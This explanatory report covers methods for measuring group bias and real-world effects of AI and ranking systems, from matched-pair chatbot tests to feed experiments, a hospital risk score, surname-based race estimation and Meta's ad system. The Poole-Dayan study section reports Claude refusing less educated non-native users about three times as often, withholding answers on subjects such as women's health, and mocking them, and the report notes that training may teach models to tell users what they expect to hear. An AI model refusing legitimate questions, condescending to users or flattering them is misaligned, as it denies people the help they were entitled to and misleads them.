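Economists have long tested employers by sending them fictional applications. For a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with names common among White Americans and 6.45% of those with names common among Black Americans, an impact ratio of 0.67.

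The same method works on an AI system and costs much less. A tester writes a set of requests, makes two versions of each that differ in one detail, sends both, and compares the answers. This requires only black-box access, and no information about the ethnicity or education of real people. The tester can make as many pairs as they like, so a small group is no harder to study than a large one.

Pairs also require a smaller sample, because both versions pose the same problem. Suppose the chatbot gives bad advice in response to only the first version in 3% of pairs, and to only the second in 1%. The gap is again 2 points, but detecting it takes about 780 pairs, compared with 3,800 people in each group when separate groups are compared.

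A single pair of answers is weak evidence that a model treats two groups differently. In one example from a 2025 study of salary advice by Aleksandra Sorokovikova and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model suggested that a woman ask for $280,000 and that a man with the same background ask for $400,000. The model might also have given two men different figures by chance. To find out, a tester has to send the same prompt many times and measure how much the answers vary.

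The measured difference can depend on which detail of the prompt signals the user's group. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave several language models statements in African American English or Standard American English and asked for judgments about the speaker. In a hypothetical criminal trial, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of Standard American English 62.1% of the time. But some of the same models gave quite favourable descriptions when asked directly about Black people, so a tester who only inserted the word "Black" into the prompts would have found little sign of bias.

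No court would decide a case this way, so the experiment shows an association in the models, not a rate of wrongful convictions. In 2025, Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary use, with messages that patients might send to a doctor. They added typing errors, extra spaces or anxious language without changing the medical facts. These changes made four LLMs, including GPT-4, roughly 7 to 9% more likely to advise patients to care for themselves at home. People who write English badly or type with difficulty would presumably receive that advice more often.

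### Users who say where they come from

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested whether models give worse answers to people who describe themselves as less educated or as non-native speakers of English. They used 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. They asked each question with a short biography of the user before it, and again with no biography for comparison. The models were GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

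All three models were significantly less accurate on the misconception questions when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker. On the science questions, Claude did significantly worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's small drop could have been chance. The largest drop was for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Among highly educated users, nationality made almost no difference to GPT-4 or Llama, though Claude did worse for those from Iran.

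Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it saw no biography. It therefore answered 89% of the questions from these users and 96.4% of those without a biography, which gives an impact ratio of 0.92, comfortably above 0.8. The same result can be reported as Claude refusing these users about three times as often. Both descriptions are correct, so a company that publishes a ratio should also publish the rates behind it.

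By reading the refusals, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found differences that a count of right and wrong answers would not have revealed. Claude used condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of its replies to less educated users, sometimes imitating broken English. It also withheld answers on subjects including nuclear power, women's health and the 9/11 attacks from less educated users from Iran or Russia, while answering other users correctly.

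The experiment's weakness is its biographies. An LLM wrote most of them, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that LLMs tend to caricature the people they imitate. Few users write a paragraph about their background before asking a science question, but the setup has become more realistic because chatbots now retain what users told them in earlier conversations. The three companies have since replaced the models several times, so these results do not describe their current ones, but anyone can repeat the experiment on a new model in an afternoon.

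### OpenAI's test of names

ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later conversations. In October 2024, OpenAI published a study of whether the name changes ChatGPT's answers. Its researchers took real user requests, sent each one again with different names attached, and had GPT-4o compare the answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* says the study covered two genders, four races and ethnicities, 66 kinds of task and six models.

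A user's name could affect the chatbot's answers in subtle ways. When asked for simple projects for "ECE", the chatbot might suggest early childhood education activities to a user with a woman's name and electrical and computer engineering projects to one with a man's. Its stories more often had a female main character if the user had a woman's name, which some users would like and others would not. The researchers therefore distinguished differences that reflected a harmful stereotype from differences in general. They found no difference in overall quality between groups. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about one case in a thousand overall, and in about one in a hundred for some tasks on older models.

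People who checked a sample of GPT-4o's judgments agreed with them more than 90% of the time about gender stereotypes but less often about race, so the findings on race are less certain. Most of the names were common in the United States, and most of the requests were in English.

The result may differ from that of Poole-Dayan and colleagues because a first name is a much weaker signal than a paragraph about somebody's schooling. Their questions also had right answers, whereas a grader comparing two stories has to decide what counts as worse. A company could truthfully say that names don't affect the quality of its model's answers even if the model gives worse answers to people who mention leaving school early.

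OpenAI responded by making the name test part of its routine checks and including it in GPT-5.5's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. For GPT-5.6, in 2026, OpenAI used more than 600 prompts on which the older GPT-4o-mini had often produced stereotypes, and again had GPT-4o grade the answers. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times harder than ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten to estimate how often a typical user would encounter a biased answer.

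This gives OpenAI a consistent way to compare successive models, and few developers publish such comparisons. But dividing by ten relies on an assumption about how the prompts relate to normal conversations, and a new model may not fail on the same prompts as GPT-4o-mini. The routine test also compares only men's and women's names, although the original study included race.

### Tests of political slant

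Developers have built similar tests for users' politics. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote questions on the same subject with different political slants, some neutral and some deliberately provocative. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* describes the five faults OpenAI looked for, such as dismissing a user's viewpoint, amplifying it, or covering one side more fully. A version of GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased). By this measure GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than the models it replaced, though a developer that uses its own model as the judge may miss faults that the judge shares with the tested model.

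The following month, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair had one request from a left-wing perspective and one from a right-wing perspective. A Claude model graded the responses as even-handed in 94% of pairs for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5, 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can rerun the test with a different grader or on newer models.

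### Looking at real conversations

Tests with invented inputs cover only the situations their designers thought of. A company that analyses its own traffic can see what people actually ask, including about the subjects that matter most to a small group. To compare groups, it needs to know which users belong to which group, and it often doesn't. It also needs to protect people's privacy. In its study of names, OpenAI had GPT-4o read private conversations and report only the overall patterns to the researchers.

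Raw comparisons of traffic are easy to misread, because groups ask for different things. Suppose a chatbot refuses 5% of questions about medicines and 1% of everything else, whoever is asking. If medicines account for 30% of women's questions and 10% of men's, the refusal rates are:

women: 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.2%

men: 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%

The chatbot refuses women more than 1.5 times as often as men, but a matched-input test would find no difference. The gap would also disappear under the usual adjustment, which compares men and women who asked about the same subject. Women would still go without answers more often, though. If the chatbot is needlessly cautious about medicines, the raw gap is the better measure of who is harmed by that caution, and a company that publishes only the adjusted figure would hide that gap.

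Measuring how a rare problem differs between groups requires a very large sample of answers. OpenAI also applied its political test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. At a rate of 0.01%, 100,000 answers would contain about ten biased ones. A group making up 2% of users would have received about 2,000 of those answers and most likely none of the ten, so OpenAI could not tell from such a sample whether that group fares better or worse than others. OpenAI has enough traffic to take a much larger sample, but outsiders cannot do so and have to accept the company's estimate.

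### Why the gap exists

An operator cannot explain away a well-measured gap by pointing out that its code never mentions race or gender. If a matched-input test changes only the name and the answers differ by more than chance, the name caused the difference, though the test does not show why the model responds to the name.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest several explanations for their results. The training data may contain common prejudices against non-native speakers. The people who rated answers during training may have preferred answers that confirmed their mistaken beliefs, which could teach a model to tell less educated users what they expect to hear. Training may also have discouraged Claude from answering when it might mislead someone. These causes would produce similar test results but need different fixes (better data, better-informed raters, or different training on when to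 refuse).

A well-designed test can rule out some causes of a difference between groups. The police test used a database with equal numbers from each group, so Black women's high rate of false matches cannot be due to a shortage of their photographs in the database. The cause could still be the photographs that Cognitec trained its software on, or something about how the software measures faces. Buolamwini and Gebru had similar difficulty identifying a cause. The standard test collections contained few darker-skinned people, and the companies' training data may well have been just as skewed, but the companies kept those data private.

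Developers can find the cause of such differences by experiment. OpenAI compared its models before and after the later stages of training and found that those stages greatly reduced harmful stereotypes linked to names. Outsiders could look for the cause inside Llama 3, whose weights are public, but they would need the developers' help to look inside GPT-4 or Claude.

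## How can effects in the world be measured once a system is in use?

Gourabathina and colleagues found that typing errors in patients' messages made LLMs more likely to advise the patients to care for themselves at home. Whether this harms patients depends on what they do next, since some will see a doctor anyway and others will stay at home and get worse. People also adapt to what a system shows them. If a feed recommends an account and someone follows it, they will keep seeing its posts even if the feed stops recommending it.

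An effect is the difference that a system makes to people:

effect = average outcome with the system − average outcome without it

Nobody can observe the same person with and without the system at the same time, so researchers compare different people. If they decide at random who gets the system, the two groups should be alike in other ways, and a difference in outcomes too large to be chance must come from the system. The comparison can mislead when people choose for themselves whether to use the system. If lonely people use a chatbot more than others, the chatbot may seem to have made them lonely.

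| Method | What researchers compare | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps a random group off the system | Users with and without it | What the system causes across the whole platform |
| Outsiders run an experiment | Volunteers whom they assign at random to different versions | What the difference causes among those volunteers |
| Comparison with later outcomes | The system's predictions and what then happened | Whether the predictions were wrong, and for whom |
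| Usage records | What different users do with the system | How common something is, but not its cause |

### Twitter's control group

When Twitter began to rank its home feed by machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the old chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. This control group included nearly 2 million accounts active each day. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used it to measure how far ranking increased the reach of politicians' posts:

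amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the posts / share of chronological-feed users who saw them) − 1

A post counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. An amplification of 0% means that ranking doesn't change the size of the audience, and 100% means that ranking doubles it.

The researchers, who included Twitter staff, followed 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries from April to mid-August 2020. In six countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference in Germany was not significant. Parties of the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

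Huszár and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared individual politicians instead of parties. Both results can be true because politicians may share an audience. Suppose two members of a party each reach 100 different people on chronological feeds, and ranking doubles each member's audience to 200. If the two new audiences don't overlap, the party's combined reach rises from 200 people to 400, an amplification of 100%. If both now reach the same 200 people, its combined reach is still 200. A company could therefore report a large gap or none from the same records.

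Users were assigned to the ranked feed at random, so this is strong evidence that ranking changed what people saw. The true effect is probably larger than the measured one, because people in the control group also saw posts shared by users of the ranked feed. But the study can't show why ranking favoured the right. It also compares parties by country without separating readers into groups, and it doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

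### Switching X's feed on and off

Only Twitter could have set up that control group. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) explains that experiments on a platform's features generally need the platform's cooperation, which researchers rarely get.

X offered its users both a ranked and a chronological feed, so outsiders could run their own experiment. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users in the United States to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

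About a quarter of these people had used the chronological feed before. Those who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The ranked feed didn't change which party people supported or how they felt about the other side.

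Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes. A small sample is unlikely to be the reason, since this part of the experiment had three times as many people as the part that tested the opposite switch.

The accounts people followed may explain the difference. New users of the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. The researchers found that these people's chronological feeds would now contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who left the ranked feed kept following the accounts they had found through it. This might also be why academics working with Meta found no political effect when they switched off the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election. Alternatively, people who had deliberately chosen X's chronological feed may differ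 from other users in some way the researchers did not measure.

Gauthier and colleagues also recorded what each feed showed. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), an earlier comparison by outsiders, also found that news outlets were much more prominent in Twitter's chronological timeline.

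When the researchers divided participants by party, the change in attitudes seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. They consider the sample too small to compare these groups reliably. They also had to rely mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, though X could have checked this from its records.

### Reordering the feed from outside

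An experiment that switches a whole feed on or off can't show which posts matter. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a study that *Science* published in November 2025, changed only one kind of post in X's feed.

Participants installed a browser extension that worked "much like an ad blocker". When they opened X, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, where an LLM checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The software treated a post as divisive if it expressed at least four of them. It then rearranged the feed before they saw it, which took about three seconds.

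The study ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. For the first three, the researchers changed nothing. For the next week, one group saw far fewer divisive posts and another saw more, each with its own control group. The 1,256 people who finished rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

| Change to the feed | Change in exposure to divisive posts | Change in warmth towards the other party | Plausible range (95%) |
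|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer divisive posts | −91% | +2.1 points | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More divisive posts | +23% | −2.5 points | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Two points is a small change for one person, but Piccardi and colleagues equate it to about three years of the recent rise in hostility between American parties. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and the true effects could be close to zero. The two groups moved in opposite directions, which is more convincing evidence of an effect. People also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed with fewer divisive posts, but not in a survey after the experiment. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X, so few can have answered to please the researchers.

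The researchers found no difference between Democrats and Republicans. They also didn't detect a change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts, which suggests that X could make this change without losing much engagement. But all the participants were Americans who supported one of the two main parties, had political posts in their feeds and agreed to use X in a desktop browser, so the experiment couldn't cover people who use only the phone app.

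Outsiders also had to work with the posts X sent to each participant. They could move a divisive post down in the feed, but they had no access to X's full stock of posts, so to show people more divisive posts, they had to take them from other participants' feeds.

### Comparing a score with later illness

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use prediction software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. It compared the product's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large hospital between 2013 and 2015 with their medical records.

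The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer choice by repeatedly replacing a healthier White patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

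Without using race, the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients could all have contributed to the difference.

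The software predicted costs with nearly equal accuracy for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The manufacturer could truthfully have published those figures, which would have made the product look fair.

The researchers trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted:

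| What the model predicted | Black patients' share of the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they corrected only a small part of the bias in the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who joined the programme. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each level of score.

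The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the software to predict a mixture of cost and health, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This is about as useful as impact evidence gets. Medical records revealed the bias, but the researchers could identify its cause only because they also knew the software's inputs and what it was built to predict. They could also check the scores of patients the programme left out, because a hospital, unlike the lender, still has records of what happened to the people it didn't choose. The study doesn't show how much sicker anyone became from being left out, since that depends on how well the programme works.

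### The case for reports on chatbots

Chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders can see even less of their effects than they can with a feed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor pointed out that nobody outside the companies knew how many people used chatbots to diagnose an illness, how often the answers were wrong, or how often users got around the filters.

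One proposal is for companies to publish regular reports, as social media platforms do, and for governments to require them if companies refuse. For each kind of harmful output, a company would explain how it defines and detects the problem, how often users encountered it and how well its safeguards worked. The reports would cover people who use a chatbot to harm others, people who rely on wrong information, and harmful content that nobody asked for, such as a false accusation against a real person.

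Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is affordable because a company needs to examine only a sample. The arithmetic supports them, since estimating a rate of around 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 conversations (1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001²), however many billions the company handles. Software can pick out the conversations about medicine, for instance, and experts can then judge the answers. The cost rises with the number of languages and kinds of harm. Companies would also worry about damaging their reputations and helping competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that exposing poor safeguards is the purpose of the reports, and that more competition would benefit the public.

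The developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use it on their own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead require reports from companies that host such models, since they expect most people to use a hosted version.

The reports would be more realistic than laboratory tests but would still mostly count outputs. For example, a report could show how often a chatbot misstated divorce law, but not how many people lost money because they believed it.

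### What developers publish about use

Social media companies have largely been free to choose which figures to include in their transparency reports, as Tech Policy Press' *Constructing transparency reporting for AI foundation models* points out. AI developers have similar freedom, and the 2025 transparency index found that they reveal little about their impact. They publish more about what people use chatbots for.

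The largest such study of ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI staff and a Harvard economist. It covered 1.58 million messages from adults on consumer plans between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. The researchers grouped users by location, stated age and whether their first name was typically male or female. Quartz reports that the share of users with typically male names fell from about 80% at first to less than half by June 2025, and that college graduates used ChatGPT for work more than others did (46% against 37%). The gender figures exclude users whose names the researchers could not classify.

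OpenAI has continued to publish data on how people use ChatGPT. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this decline left practical advice as the most common use, at 28.1%. Researchers can use these figures to identify the uses that matter most, but the figures don't measure whether the advice was good. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* nevertheless presents the results of its 2025 study as support for the company's belief that access to AI should be "a basic right".

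Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to study conversations with Claude. An AI model summarises the conversations and sorts them into groups, and staff see only groups large enough to hide any individual. Anthropic's Economic Index uses this method to report which work tasks people give to Claude, and since September 2025 it has compared countries and US states. In June 2025 the company reported that people sought emotional support, advice or companionship in 2.9% of Claude conversations. Their language became slightly more positive as these conversations went on, but Anthropic cautioned that this did not show a lasting benefit.

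In January 2026, Anthropic researchers and academics searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might undermine a user's judgment. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In most cases they could measure only the potential, because they couldn't see what people did after closing the chat.

### Distress in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress in October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people were in more than one category. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer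 calculated that 0.07% meant 560,000 people. By the same arithmetic, 0.15% is 1.2 million.

The estimates are uncertain because even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when detecting something rare. Suppose 500 in every million users are in a mental health crisis. A detector that catches 80% of them, and wrongly flags only 0.03% of everyone else, will miss 100 people in crisis and flag 400, along with 300 who aren't in crisis. Counting everyone it flags would give a rate of 0.07% when the true rate is 0.05%. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms, and that later figures may not be comparable with these.

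The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused any distress. People in crisis may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, and it may help some of them. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who use it differently. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI tried this by randomly assigning nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT in different ways, such as by text or voice, for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier at the end, but participants chose how much to use it, so the loneliness may have come first.

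OpenAI's main evidence of progress is about the model's answers rather than their effects on users. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced the rate of answers that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model met those standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. Clinicians who judged sample answers agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases, so even the definition of a good answer is open to dispute. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a broader test, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 mental health experts, but this test also scores only the model's answers.

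### Teenagers and break reminders

In October 2026, OpenAI released its first figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but it is a poor measure of how the heaviest users are affected.

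OpenAI also reported that when teenagers were shown a reminder to take a break, they paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations. According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company considers this a sign that its safeguards work. But people who have been chatting for a long time may be about to stop anyway. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by showing it to a random half of the users due to see it, then comparing how soon each half stops.

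On the day OpenAI released these figures, the non-profit Common Sense Media published a test of the same product. It set up more than a dozen accounts and held conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. ChatGPT often alerted the linked parent late or not at all, and Common Sense Media judged the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests had probably ended too soon. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that none of those triggered a prompt alert. OpenAI has the records that could settle the dispute, including how often real parents received an alert and how quickly.

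Developers mostly give details by group for ordinary use and leave them out for harm:

| Published figures | Groups compared |
|---|---|
| What people use ChatGPT for | Age, gender, location and education |
| What work people give to Claude | Countries and US states |
| Signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or attachment in ChatGPT conversations | None |
| Emotional conversations with Claude | None |
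| Time spent on ChatGPT by teenagers | None within the age group |

A reader therefore can't learn whether young men or older women show more signs of crisis on ChatGPT, or whether the 2025 update helped people who write in Spanish as much as those who write in English.

### Should disclosure focus on effects?

There is a good argument that effects are what ultimately matter. A feed that favours one party does little political harm if everyone ignores it, and a biased health score does none if doctors always correct it. Measuring effects can also overturn reasonable assumptions. Gauthier and colleagues found no sign that returning to X's chronological feed undoes the influence of its ranked feed, though someone who knew only that the ranked feed favoured conservative posts might expect it to.

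But evidence of effects arrives late. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023 and published it in February 2026, after X had rewritten the feed. Obermeyer and colleagues published their results four years after the last patient records they studied. With chatbots, even the company may learn of harm too late to prevent it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review. Someone with the code or weights can look for faults before the public uses a system.

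Effects also depend on where and when people use a system. The same post may anger Americans during an election campaign and bore them a year later. A chatbot's advice to wait before seeing a doctor is more dangerous for someone who lives hours from a hospital. A company can therefore publish a sound study from one country that is of little use to people elsewhere.

Rare harms are especially hard to measure. Suppose a serious harm affects 10 in every 100,000 users a year, and a new feature raises this to 12. An experiment would need about 4.3 million people in each group to detect the change reliably, by the formula for comparing two rates, and no outsider could recruit that many. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, so a control group of 1%, like Twitter's, would contain 12 million. OpenAI could run such an experiment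 on an ordinary feature, but it could hardly justify withholding a promising suicide safeguard from millions of people to test whether it works.

Measuring a harm well may not show how to fix it. Huszár and colleagues knew that Twitter's ranking favoured the right but not which part of the ranking was responsible, so they had no change to recommend. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem by testing a possible remedy, which X could adopt without anyone first explaining how its own model ranks posts. Obermeyer and colleagues found a remedy because they knew that the software had been trained to predict cost. If they had seen only the scores and the illnesses, they could have proved that the software disadvantaged Black patients, but they would have had to guess the cause.

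## What makes results by group hard to produce and easy to distort?

The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had a record of each patient's race, but most operators lack such data. The lender knows its applicants' ages because it asks for a date of birth, but American law generally forbids lenders to ask about race except for mortgages. European data protection law treats ethnicity and health as especially sensitive, so a company needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to record them. Companies that run chatbots and social networks seldom ask users about disability or income, and many users would refuse to answer.

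These restrictions protect people, since a list of users by race or disability could leak or help someone discriminate. But they also let a company say truthfully that it has no evidence of treating groups differently, when it has never been able to check for any.

### Guessing race from a surname and an address

American companies and agencies often fill the gap with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses two kinds of census figures, which *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) describes: how common a surname is within each racial group, and the racial make-up of the area where a person lives. For each group, the analyst multiplies the two:

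group's score = share of the group with this surname × group's share of the area's population

probability that the person belongs to the group = group's score / sum of all groups' scores

Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone is either Black or White, and that one in 1,000 Black people and one in 4,000 White people have a certain surname. In an area that is 60% Black, the scores are 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006 for Black and 0.00025 × 0.4 = 0.0001 for White, so someone with that surname has a 0.0006 / 0.0007 = 86% chance of being Black. In an area that is 10% Black, the chance falls to 31%. The analyst can then assign each person to any group with a probability above 50%, or count the person in the first area as 0.86 of a Black applicant and 0.14 of a White one.

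The method often goes wrong because it assumes that people of the same race have the same mix of surnames wherever they live. Americans of Vietnamese and Indian descent, for example, both count as Asian in the census figures but have different surnames and tend to live in different places. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, found that the resulting errors run in a consistent direction within a subpopulation, so a larger sample won't cancel them out. They improved the estimates by adding voter records, which show where each surname is common.

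Estimates of race based on surnames can also be wrong when a woman has taken her husband's surname, because the name is evidence of his race and not hers. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) shows that the resulting bias is the product of three quantities: how common such surnames are, how much less likely the method is to classify these women correctly, and how far they differ from other women of their race in whatever the analyst is measuring. If any of the three is zero, there is no bias.

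For impact reporting, the most worrying problem is that wrong guesses tend to shrink the gap. Suppose the lender approves 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. It has to guess their race, and 20% of the people it labels Black are White, while 10% of those it labels White are Black. If the mistakes are otherwise random, its records will show:

approval rate of people labelled Black = 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 60% = 48%

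approval rate of people labelled White = 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 45% = 58.5%

The ratio is now 0.82, so the lender has moved above the 0.8 rule of thumb without treating anyone differently. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) reports that BISG generally understates racial disparities in this way and proposes a statistical correction. The correction assumes that surname has no bearing on the outcome among people who share a race, an area and other recorded characteristics. That seems reasonable if software makes the decision without using the name, but less so if a loan officer sees it.

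Published margins of error rarely reflect these problems. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) explains that the usual margin covers only sampling error, not uncertainty about who belongs to which group. BISG also can't supply other missing facts, such as whether someone is disabled, because a surname doesn't indicate them.

### Meta's housing advertisements

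The best-documented use of BISG to change a large system began with a lawsuit. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that Facebook discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics in choosing who would see housing advertisements. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* gives 27 June 2026 as the end of the court's oversight.

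The system compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the people who see this one. Meta counts impressions, meaning each time an advertisement appears to someone, and works out each group's share:

variance = ½ × sum, over all groups, of |group's share of the eligible audience's impressions − group's share of this advertisement's impressions|

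Suppose 60% of the eligible audience's impressions go to White users, 15% to Black users, 15% to Hispanic users and 10% to others. A landlord's advertisement goes 70% to White users, 9% to Black users, 12% to Hispanic users and 9% to others. The differences are 10, 6, 3 and 1 points, so the variance is 10%. The advertisement would meet the looser of the settlement's two limits, even though Black users' share of its impressions is 40% below their share of the eligible audience's impressions.

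Meta holds an automatic auction each time it has space to fill, and the advertiser's bid helps decide the winner. While a housing advertisement runs, the system keeps measuring the variance and raises or lowers the bid for particular viewers to make the two audiences more similar. It takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race with BISG, using a 50% cut-off. Meta adds random noise to the totals and keeps no record of any individual's estimated race.

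The settlement didn't require every advertisement to stay within the limits. It set a target for the share that must. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024, for advertisements with at least 300 impressions:

| Group | Limit on variance | Target share of advertisements | Share Meta reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
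| Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted. It recalculated the shares from totals that Meta supplied and got identical figures. It had no data on individual users, so it tested Meta's procedure on 10 million invented users. The test results were sensitive to the 50% cut-off for race, but Guidehouse accepted the cut-off as normal practice.

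Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran each advertisement twice, once declaring it as housing to switch the system on. They drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter register, a rare public record that includes race. In all 18 pairs where they measured race, the variance was above 10% with the system off and below 10% with it on. They had to estimate Meta's baseline from the average of the advertisements with the system on, so the variance for those advertisements was almost bound to look low. But the system clearly changed who saw the advertisements. The share of a hair product advertisement that went to Black users fell from 60–65% to 43–44% when it was declared as housing.

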